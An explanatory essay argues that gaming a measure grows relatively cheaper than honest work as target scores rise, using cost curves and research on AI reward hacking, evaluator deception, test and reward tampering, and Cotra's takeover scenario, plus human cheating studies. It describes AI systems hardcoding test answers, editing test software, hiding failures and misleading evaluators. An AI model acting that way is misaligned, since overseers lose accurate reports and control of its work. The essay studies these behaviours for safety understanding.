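# Why gaming a measure becomes relatively easier as the score being maximised rises

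## Proxies, scores and the ways to raise a score

Gaming a measure means raising a score without achieving more of what the score is meant to measure. Pupils do it when they copy homework, and scientists do it when they pad their records with weak papers. AI systems do it too, and researchers usually call this reward hacking or specification gaming. One argument is that gaming becomes relatively easier as the target score rises, because honest work gets much harder near the top of the scale and cheating often does not.

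Suppose a company asks an AI coding system to fix a fault in a program that converts dates between calendars. The company wants a fix that works for every date, breaks nothing else and leaves code that other programmers can maintain. This is the true objective, which is what the people who set the task want the system to achieve. The company can't measure it directly, so it writes forty tests, each of which gives the program a date and compares its answer with the right one. The number of tests passed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and its value is the score. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a test suite, but it could be a person, a learned model or an institution such as an examination board.

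The system can reach forty out of forty in two ways. It can find and fix the fault in the converter, which raises the score by achieving more of the true objective. Or it can game the test by writing a program that recognises the forty test dates and returns stored answers, which earns the same score but leaves the converter as broken as before.

Developers use tests like these to train coding systems as well as to grade them. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team builds training tasks from changes that programmers have made to real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each change, it restores the faulty version of the project and accepts the tests only if they fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. This shows only that the tests can tell one broken program from one working program, not that they match the task as described. They can still pass a wrong solution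 (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). False negatives are common enough to matter. OpenAI pointed out in a 2026 review of coding benchmarks that tests from real projects can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

The gap between a score and the true objective can be large even where nobody suspects gaming. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the programmers who decide what goes into a project) review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had actually accepted. They rejected AI-written changes that did not fix the problem,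 broke other code or were poorly written. METR does not read this as a limit on what the systems can do, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025.

### Gaps, deception and tampering

The simplest kind of gaming exploits a gap in the measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything. The measure worked as written, as it does with the forty stored answers, where every test runs correctly but the tests cover only forty dates.

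Deception is gaming that works by giving the evaluator a false belief about what the system has achieved. The standard example comes from early work on training AI systems with human judgements, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people watched short video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on screen to be holding the object. To fix this, the researchers drew thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

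Tampering changes the scoring process itself. A coding system tampers if it deletes the tests it fails, or edits the software that runs them so that it always reports success. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares tampering to an employee breaking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their salary. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery of a user's political views, and then gave it access to a version of its own training code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training made no attempt in 100,000 trials. The set-up was deliberately artificial. The training rewarded dishonesty, and the researchers told the model that it was in training.

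These kinds of gaming can overlap. In seven trials, Anthropic's model combined tampering with deception by hiding what it had done. Several kinds can also appear during ordinary training. The Qwen Team's automated review of one of its models on coding tasks flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of runs, tampering with the tests in about 4% and tampering with the software around them in about 8%. These figures count suspicious behaviour rather than successful cheats. The team had already closed many loopholes, and runs with these behaviours passed less often than average.

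### Deception as induced overestimation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give deception a formal definition. Let s be everything that happens in a run and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator does not see s, only some observation of it, such as a video clip or a log file. From the observation the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Call this apparent value G_obs(s). The overestimation error is then

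E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

Take a real grasp to be worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the hand hovers in front of the object and a viewer is 90% sure that it is holding it, the apparent value is 0.9, the true value is 0 and the error is 0.9. If the white lines bring the viewer's confidence down to 5%, the error falls to 0.05. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if it both looks better to the evaluator and has a larger average overestimation error than the policy that would truly serve the evaluator best. Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees no error in the log cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If the user tends to assume the step was skipped, a hidden failure looks better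 than a visible one, and training on the user's judgements will favour hiding failures.

None of this requires the system to intend anything. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, stresses in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that trial and error is enough, so long as misleading behaviour is what survives. He compares it to a child who sweeps dirt under the sofa because the parents inspect only the floor. One awkward consequence is that whether behaviour counts as deceptive depends partly on the evaluator. If someone foolishly concludes from an open refrigerator door that the robot has cleaned the whole house, a robot that opens the door might count as deceptive. Emmons answers that the definition fits best where an optimisation process has selected the behaviour because of the belief it produces. This seems right, and behaviour selected in this way is also what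 matters for gaming.

Failures with a half-informed evaluator do not always involve deception. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations contain no randomness, a policy that appears best but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Overjustification means spending effort on looking good at the expense of the task, as when an assistant floods the user with accurate progress reports that are not worth the user's time to read.

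Under this definition, a program can game a test suite but cannot strictly deceive it, because a test suite only compares outputs with expected outputs and has no beliefs. The deception happens later, when a manager reads "40 of 40 passed" and concludes that the converter works.

### Reward models and optimisation pressure

In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated some 70 hours of experience. Nobody could have judged all of that experience by hand, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the human choices and used it to score the robot. Such a reward model is now a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions,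 collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The preferences usually take the form of pairs. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

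Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The result is a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for what people want. If the judges overrated certain answers, the reward model will learn to overrate them too, so a deception that worked on the judges will also raise the automatic score. The reward model also makes its own mistakes, which are gaps in the measure too.

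Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. For the date converter, this means generating a hundred candidate programs and submitting the one that passes the most tests. Raising n raises the pressure without changing the model.

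The other common way is reinforcement learning, which does change the model, by making high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, and they measure the drift by KL divergence. In words, this is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes each output than the old one did:

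D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π is the new model and π_ref the old one, usually called the reference model. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A new model that always gives an answer which the old one gave once in a thousand tries has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. Training then seeks the model with the highest value of

(average score) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

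where β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution: the ideal new model multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. If two answers differ by 3 points, a β of 1 shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 20 towards the higher score, and a β of 0.5 by about 400. A weaker penalty therefore means more pressure.

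KL divergence also lets researchers compare the two methods on one scale. Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper limit. If a model gives two answers, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.7, however many samples are drawn. For long texts, where the same answer rarely comes up twice, the formula is close to exact as long as n is not too large.

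The KL penalty measures how unusual an output was for the old model, not whether the output is honest or gamed. If the old model produced a brilliant repair and a clever cheat once in a million attempts each, both get the same penalty, so only a difference in their scores can make training favour one over the other.

### Goodhart's law and the added claim

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to almost any target that went wrong, which has made it rather vague. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the top scorers are on average worse than their scores suggest. In the extremal variant, pushing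 the proxy to extreme values leads to conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own aims breaks the link by acting on the proxy.

All four concern what happens to the relation between a proxy and a goal, but none compares the difficulty of raising the score honestly with that of raising it by gaming. The present argument adds this comparison. Its claim is that the relative difficulty of the two changes with the score, so even if honest work is the easier way to get a middling score on a task, gaming may be the easier way to get a very high one.

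This also differs from Krakovna and colleagues' point that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole a weaker one would miss. Their point compares algorithms, while the argument about difficulty can keep the same algorithm and raise only the target score. To get from thirty-nine tests to forty, an honest date converter may have to handle the eleven days that Britain dropped from its calendar in 1752, while the program with stored answers needs only one more answer.

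## The argument as two cost curves

Two curves extend this comparison from the date converter to other tasks. One gives the cost of reaching each score by honest work, and the other gives the cost of reaching it by gaming. Cost can mean a person's hours, money, computing time or the number of attempts a search needs to succeed. For gaming, it also includes the effort of avoiding detection and the risk of a penalty.

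If the honest curve climbs faster, the two curves will usually cross. Above the crossover score, where they meet, gaming costs less than honest work. The difficulty gap at any score is the honest cost minus the gaming cost, so it is negative where honest work costs less and positive where gaming does.

Several authors have made parts of this argument, but none seems to have set it out in full, so the four premises below are a reconstruction.

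### Four premises

1. The honest route gets steeply more expensive as the score rises. On some tasks its cost becomes infinite, because no honest work could reach the score.
2. Gaming gets more expensive more slowly. Often most of the cost lies in finding the exploit, and using it to get a higher score costs little more.
3. The process that produces the work selects on the score, so it favours whichever route reaches that score more cheaply.
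4. Scrutiny does not increase fast enough with the score to restore the balance.

The honest curve tends to be steep because people and machines usually make the easy improvements first. A converter that applies a few simple rules will get most dates right, and the ones it gets wrong are the awkward exceptions. If one of the forty tests contains a wrong answer, a correct converter fails that test, so no amount of effort can raise the honest score above thirty-nine. The program with stored answers stores the wrong answer along with the others and scores forty.

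Most of the effort for that program comes at the start, in finding out which dates the tests use. The curve for tampering can be even flatter. A system that edits the test software to report success every time needs no more effort to score forty than to score ten.

The third premise doesn't require anyone to prefer cheating. A process that selects programs only by score does not favour the working converter, and if time is short it is more likely to arrive at the program that takes less work to write. Experiments are needed to show whether AI training finds and keeps the easier route.

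Scrutiny makes gaming harder. If a programmer reads the code of every converter that scores forty, a long list of stored dates will stand out, so the system will need to disguise it better. If such checks became stricter as quickly as honest work became harder, the curves might never cross.

Write H(s) for the honest cost of reaching score s and G(s) for the gaming cost, including the cost of getting past any checks. The difficulty gap is then

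D(s) = H(s) − G(s).

At low scores D is often negative, since easy honest work takes little effort, while even a simple exploit takes some effort to find. Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that D grows as s rises. Suppose D starts at −20 and grows by at least 5 with each extra point. Then it must reach zero within four points and stay positive afterwards. This is the claim about costs. Premise 3 adds the claim about behaviour, that the process will tend to game once the target passes the crossover. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance because they think the exploit rarely turns up in training.

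The scale also has to extend past the point where the curves cross. If they would cross at 6 but the maximum score is 5, honest work is easier than gaming at every possible score.

### A worked example

Suppose that reaching score s costs s² by honest work and 30 + s by gaming. (These numbers are only for illustration.) At s = 4, honest work costs 16 and gaming costs 34, so honest work is much cheaper. At s = 6 both cost 36. At s = 10, honest work costs 100 and gaming only 40. The difficulty gap is

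s² − s − 30 = (s − 6)(s + 5),

which is zero at s = 6 and positive at every higher score, so the crossover score is 6. The contrast is sharper for the last point alone. Going from 9 to 10 costs 19 more by honest work and 1 more by gaming.

The same curves also show how high a score each route can reach on a fixed budget. With a budget of 25, a process can reach 5 honestly and can't use the exploit at all. With 40, it can reach about 6.3 honestly or 10 by gaming, and with 100, it can reach 10 honestly or 70 by gaming. Gaming can become the better option either because people demand a higher score or because a process that is maximising its score has a larger budget. These two causes are easy to confuse, and most earlier versions of the argument are about the second, where AI systems become more powerful.

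Making the exploit three times as hard to find, which raises the fixed cost from 30 to 90, moves the crossover only from 6 to 10, because the honest cost grows with the square of the score. If one exploit works on ten tasks, the original fixed cost of 30 comes to 3 per task, and the crossover falls to about 2.3. Honest skill can also carry over between tasks, since a programmer who has learned how calendars work will repair the next converter faster. Reuse therefore favours gaming only where the exploit carries over better than the skill does.

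### Mixing honest work and gaming

Real work is rarely all honest or all gamed. A student might learn most of a course and copy the hardest exercises. To allow for this, let x be the number of points that come from honest work and y the number that come from gaming, so that x + y = s. Honest points cost x² in total and gamed points cost 6 each, with no fixed cost:

total cost = x² + 6y.

Once a system has x honest points, further honest work costs about 2x per point. Gaming costs 6 per point, so honest work costs less while x is below 3 and more after that. The lowest-cost plan is therefore to earn up to 3 points honestly and game the rest.

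| Target score | Honest points | Gamed points | Gamed share | Cost of the cheapest plan | Cost of honest work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 15 | 16 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 75% | 63 | 144 |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 90% | 171 | 900 |

Here a higher target leaves the honest work unchanged at 3 points. If someone raises the target from 4 to 30 and the score follows, the whole increase comes from gaming rather than better work.

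The result is worse if the exploit has a fixed cost. Suppose that a system incurs a cost of 16 before it can game a single point. For targets below 7, gaming would save less than 16, so the lowest-cost plan is entirely honest. At 7, both plans cost 49. Above 7, the plan that uses the exploit costs less, and the system again does only 3 points of honest work and games the rest. Raising the target from 7 to 8 therefore increases the score but cuts the honest work from 7 points to 3.

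These examples depend heavily on the shape of the gaming curve. If gamed points became harder to get in the same way as honest ones, with a cost of y², the lowest-cost plan would always be half honest and half gamed, whether the target was 4 or 30. That would still be a serious problem, but raising the target would not increase the gamed share.

### Relative and absolute ease

The argument is only that gaming becomes easier relative to honest work. In the first example, the cost of gaming still rises, from 34 at a score of 4 to 40 at a score of 10. Gaming becomes the lower-cost route only because the cost of honest work rises much faster.

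"Relatively easier" can also refer to either the difference in effort between the two routes or the ratio. If an honest point always takes 10 units of effort and a gamed point always takes 9, the difference grows from 1 unit after one point to 100 units after a hundred, but gaming takes 10% less effort throughout. Both measures give the same crossover score, so the distinction matters mainly for judging how strong the incentive to game has become.

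Gaming can be relatively easier than honest work and still not happen. With a budget of 25 and a target of 10, gaming takes 60 units less than honest work, but both take more than 25, so the system misses the target. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (Steinhardt, 2023) explains why deception in particular may be too hard for a weak system. To deceive people well, a language model needs to work out what they already know and which sources they are likely to check. The text that models learn from contains less about this than about politeness or telling the truth. People also punish blatant lies severely when they catch them. A weak system may therefore do best by answering honestly, even if its honest answers earn a mediocre score.

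People and systems may also avoid gaming even when it is easier. A programmer who would never fake a test result has, in effect, an infinite cost of gaming. The argument applies to processes that optimise only for the score, and to people to the extent that they do the same.

### Where the premises fail

Honest work does not always get steeply harder as the score rises. Suppose the company replaces its forty tests with four hundred, each on a different date, and that a correct converter costs 60 to write while each stored answer costs 1. Passing forty tests by gaming costs 40, which is less than writing the converter. Passing all four hundred by gaming costs 400, but honest work still costs only 60, because a converter that works for every date passes any number of tests. Premise 1 fails in this case, and the crossover is reversed, with gaming costing less below a score of 60 and honest work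 costing less above it.

Something similar may happen when language models learn to predict text. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) points out that a model can predict many kinds of text fairly well from crude statistics, and can predict a narrow kind, such as wedding announcements in one newspaper, by memorising examples. To predict many kinds very accurately, it would have to memorise far too much. Cotra argues that this pushes models to learn more general principles, such as how cause and effect work. The more demanding target makes the shortcut less attractive, although her essay mainly argues that training with human feedback will reward deception.

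Premise 2 fails for a chess rating earned against honest opponents. Raising a high rating by playing better is very hard, so premise 1 holds, but there is no easier way to raise it. Under the Elo system, the usual way to calculate ratings, a player gains points only by doing better than the two players' ratings predict. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If a rating can move by at most 10 points in one game, a win adds only 0.9 and a loss takes away 9.1. Players whose ratings already match their strength therefore gain nothing on average, even by playing only beginners. Extra points become easy to get again if friends agree to lose or the player gets moves from a hidden chess program.

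Premise 2 fails more completely when proofs are checked by a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an invalid proof. No amount of effort will get a bad proof past it, so the cost of gaming is infinite however hard the theorem is to prove. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers whether people could make AI systems honest by requiring them to justify their claims. She thinks this would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take unusually little effort and are unusually decisive. In policy, economics or parts of biology, people would have to judge less conclusive arguments, which leave much more room for persuasive mistakes.

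A weaker check is easy to mistake for a sound one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a completely invented argument the same score. This can happen if a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, since a model can guess the answer and make up the reasoning. Even a sound verifier checks a proof only against the theorem as written. If someone accidentally wrote an easier theorem than the one they cared about, a valid proof of it earns the full score but leaves the intended theorem unproved.

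Some exploits have a low cost but yield only a few points. Suppose that the cost of honest work is again s², and that an exploit can add 2 points at a cost of 1 but can't add more. The system will probably use it at any target. The exploit supplies half the score at a target of 4 but only a fifth at a target of 10, where the system has to earn the other 8 points honestly. Premise 2 fails here because the cost of gaming becomes infinite after 2 points, so the gamed share falls as the target rises. However, the exploit saves more at higher targets. It cuts the cost from 16 to 5 at a target of 4, and from 100 to 65 at a target of 10, so the system has a stronger reason to use it even as its share of the score shrinks.

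In all these cases, gaming does not become the main source of points at high scores, and this depends more on the measure than on how clever or well-meaning the system is. Four hundred tests limit gaming better than forty only if the system has to answer each one separately. If it can edit the test software, it can game all the tests with the same fixed effort, however many there are.

### Earlier versions of the argument

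The closest early statement of the argument is an older passage by Paul Christiano, which Carl Shulman quotes in the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes an AI system that searches for actions whose results people will rate highly. The system can either make the world good or control what reaches its sensors. Christiano argued that there are far fewer constraints on sensor readings than on the world, so controlling the sensors can produce "much more desirable-looking outcomes, much more easily". He explained why one route to a high rating is easier than the other, but he did not describe how the difficulty of each route changes with the rating, or suggest that honest work would be the easier route to a modest rating.

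His reply to Shulman also gives a good reason not to assume that the exploit is easy. He expects that people will probably avoid the most overt failures for a long time, including AI systems that corrupt their own sensors. Most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI system could recognise and give a low reward. He thinks this defence will break down eventually, but quite late. In terms of the cost curves, an exploit may take very little effort to use once finished but a lot of effort to reach, because all the half-finished versions score badly.

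Christiano's main essay argues more broadly that it is already easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and that machine learning will widen the gap by making it possible to try huge numbers of strategies. He contrasts persuading someone with helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Each pair contains two different goals, so the comparison is not quite between two ways of reaching one score. In his account, the search becomes more powerful over time, which corresponds to a larger budget in the worked example. His version of premise 4 is that people will correct bad measures for a while, but correcting them will eventually become too complex for human reasoning and will need its own trial and error, guided by another easily measured goal.

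In a comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Christiano explains that selection favours easily measured goals. Successful people and organisations tend to pursue such goals because doing so is easier, and they then outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. He does not assume that competition becomes fiercer. His account is close to premise 3, with competition between organisations playing the role that training plays for an AI system.

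Wang and colleagues come closest to putting the argument in terms of cost. In their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, people care about many things at once, such as truth, tone and safety, and an evaluator has to compress them into a single score. This leaves blind spots where the score stays high while the quality falls. According to the hypothesis, training pushes models into these blind spots because high scores are "computationally cheaper" there. For example, a model might produce longer or more confident answers because this is easier than reasoning better. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and training pushes harder on the score. The hypothesis combines premises 2 and 3, but it rests on a general account of how evaluators work. Wang and colleagues do not measure how hard it is to reach different scores by gaming the measure or by improving quality.

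Cotra's essay compares rewards rather than costs. She imagines a company that trains a powerful model, which she calls Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of tasks and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. The people who judge Alex will sometimes be wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun than for reporting it. A strategy of appearing honest while watching for such opportunities therefore receives more reward than plain honesty, unless the training contains no case where Alex could tell that a lie would be rewarded more, in which case the two can tie. Better-informed judges and tests for cheating would change which lies are rewarded, but in her view they probably wouldn't remove every opportunity.

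None of this requires a high target, since Alex gains from telling a judge what the judge wants to hear on easy questions as well as hard ones. In the *Appendices*, Cotra also allows that breaking into the computers that record the rewards might consistently be harder than earning rewards in more normal ways, which could still include a good deal of manipulation. For that exploit, the curves might never cross within the range of scores that matters. Her argument supports the claim that training on a score can favour deception, but not that it favours deception more as the score rises.

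Steinhardt does describe a sharp switch from honesty to deception. In his example, people rate outputs from 1 to 7. A good honest output gets 6, a deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive one gets 1 if somebody does. If p is the chance of getting away with it, deception pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which means when p is above about 91%. A system that could fool people 90% of the time would gain nothing by trying, and one that could do so 92% of the time would gain by always trying. Steinhardt adds that the change would be smoother in practice, because some questions make deception easier than others. The switch comes from an increase in the system's ability to deceive, and the rating for good work stays at 6 throughout.

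If the task is so hard that the best honest output gets only 4, and the ratings for deception stay the same, deception gets a higher rating on average when p is above about 55%. A system that can fool people 70% of the time would score higher by being honest on the easier task and deceiving on the harder one, as long as deception isn't easier to catch on the harder task.

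## Human performance measures: when targets outrun honest effort

Schools and employers were setting targets for people long before developers trained AI systems, so they have a longer record of how rising targets affect honest work. That record is hard to interpret because several things tend to change at once. A salesperson may start faking sales because the target went up, because the bonus got bigger, or because she is one sale short with an hour to go. The argument that gaming becomes relatively easier as scores rise is about the first cause, the higher target. The other two can tempt people to cheat even when the target is easy.

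### Effort drawn away from unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the test measures, and t₂ into skills such as creative thinking, which it does not. The score is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, and the pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward per point. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, she chooses her efforts to maximise

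αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂),

where C is what the effort costs her. She adds effort to basic skills until a little more would cost her as much as it earns. If the two kinds of teaching compete for her time and energy, a higher α leaves less for creative thinking, which she would otherwise have taught to some extent without any bonus. The best reward for the school is then

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more of each kind of teaching. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of t₂ the teacher gives up for each extra unit of t₁. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 3, a unit of creative thinking is worth 4, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of creative thinking. The best reward is then 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If each extra unit displaces a whole unit instead, the formula gives −1,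 and the school should pay no bonus even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he works carefully, and careless work is worth nothing to her. The builder is willing to put in some hours for a fixed fee and finds all kinds of work equally tiring. Even a tiny bonus for speed then moves all his effort to speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

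These results concern the size of the reward, since the contract pays a rate per point and has no target to raise. The model also assumes premise 1, that honest effort gets steeply harder, rather than testing it. The diverted effort is still real work, since a teacher who drills basic skills has taught them. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss manipulation of the measure only in a footnote, where the employer has to weigh the effort wasted on it against the extra work the incentive produces.

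### When an evaluator can induce honest effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat gaming as a separate activity that competes with honest work. A person has E hours and spends x_j of them on activity j. The evaluator can't see the hours, only features such as a test mark:

F_i = f_i(Σ_j a_ji · x_j), where Σ_j x_j ≤ E.

An hour of activity j contributes a_ji to feature i, and f_i turns the total into marks, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the features into a final score, and the person divides the hours to maximise it.

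In their classroom example, studying raises both the test mark and the homework mark, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying raises only the homework mark. Let s_T and s_W be what an hour of study contributes to the test and the homework, c_T what an hour of cheating contributes to the test, and c_W what an hour of copying contributes to the homework. The teacher can find weights for the two marks that make full-time study the student's best plan exactly when

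s_T / c_T + s_W / c_W ≥ 1.

Each fraction is the number of hours of cheating or copying needed to match an hour of study on one piece of work. If study contributes 2 to each mark, and cheating and copying each contribute 5 to their own mark, the fractions add up to 0.8. The student can get the same marks in 48 minutes and use the other 12 to raise them further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can persuade the student to study. If cheating and copying each contribute only 3, the fractions add up to 1.33 and a grading scheme can persuade the student to study, even though gaming is the faster way to raise either mark alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scheme of this kind can induce a given mix of activities, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

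The condition doesn't depend on how much effort the student has to spend (E) or how quickly marks become harder to earn (f), because study and cheating go through the same f. When the next test mark takes twice as much study, it also takes twice as much cheating. For any single mark, the model therefore rules out premise 2, that gaming gets harder more slowly than honest work does.

However, the weights that work depend on E and f, so a grading scheme that works at low scores can fail at high ones. Suppose, for illustration, that test marks grow in proportion to effort but homework marks have diminishing returns, so that after x hours of study another hour adds 2 test marks and 20/(10 + 2x) homework marks. If both marks count equally, study at first earns 4 marks an hour, while cheating on the test earns 3. After five hours, study earns 2 + 1 = 3 marks an hour, the same as cheating, and after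 that it earns less. A student with ten hours will therefore study for five and cheat for five. To get all ten hours of study, the teacher has to give homework at least one and a half times the weight of the test. Gaming increases with the score in this example because study beats cheating only while it still adds enough to the homework mark.

Many real assessments have a pass mark, and people who have passed gain nothing from a higher score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate the measure, which takes less effort but may fail. People just below the pass mark manipulate, and if improvement takes enough effort, so does everyone else who acts at all. In this model, raising the pass mark changes who is close to it but doesn't by itself make people prefer gaming, because the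 general pattern depends only on how much effort the two actions take and how well they work.

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by Harris and colleagues, in which assessment is repeated and real improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming does not. The evaluator can then induce a wider range of desirable behaviour.

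### Near misses in a word game

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), 154 students had one minute in each of seven rounds to make as many words as they could from a set of seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of the people in a pilot study had managed, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate boxes and believed nobody could match them, but the researchers could, because the last set of letters was different for each student.

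| Instructions | Students | Rounds with nine valid words | Average share of missed rounds claimed as successes | Students with at least one false claim | False claims after making exactly eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 12% | 3% | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Goal of nine | 44 | 13% | 8% | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Goal of nine and $2 | 53 | 24% | 13% | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Having a goal made false claims more common. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since careless students should also have failed to claim some of their real successes, and in the two goal groups false claims were significantly more common than such oversights. The money made no significant difference beyond the goal itself. Students were more likely to lie when they had come close to the goal. Those with goals who lied about some missed rounds and admitted others averaged 7.5 words in the rounds they lied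 about and 5.0 in the rounds they admitted.

This complicates premise 2. Ticking the box takes the same effort after two words as after eight, so gaming seems equally easy at either score, but students still lied more when the lie was small. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that small lies are easier to justify and that near misses are more painful to admit. If the first explanation is right, lying gets harder as the real score falls further below the target, at least for people with a conscience. A goal of fifteen words would have given more students a reason to lie but left fewer of them within one word of success, so it might have led to more false claims or fewer. The experiment used only one goal, so it doesn't show which.

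Other research does vary how hard the goals are. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports from laboratory and field studies that goals for results increase unethical behaviour, and that harder goals increase it more. Goals for learning reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. The effect of harder goals supports the argument more directly than the word game does, although it doesn't show whether people cheated because honest success took more effort. People may also get tired. Notre Dame's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals* describes a study by Ordóñez and Welsh suggesting that a series of high goals wears down people's resistance to cheating. In that case, people would become more willing to game a measure over time even if the goal stayed the same.

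### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who cheated on behalf of their pupils. They had Chicago pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000, more than 700,000 pupil-years of data. Because few people confess to altering answer sheets, Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of it.

One sign was a jump in a class's marks that disappeared the next year. Let g be the rank of a class's average gain among all classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The measure was

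g(this year)² + (1 − g(next year))².

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.8, while a class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 both years and score only about 0.9.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. The two signs were nearly unrelated in most classes, but the share of classes with a large jump and fall rose sharply among those with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes to estimate how many such cases would occur by chance, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs used. This is probably too low, because the method missed more than 40% of cases when they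 tested it by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class.

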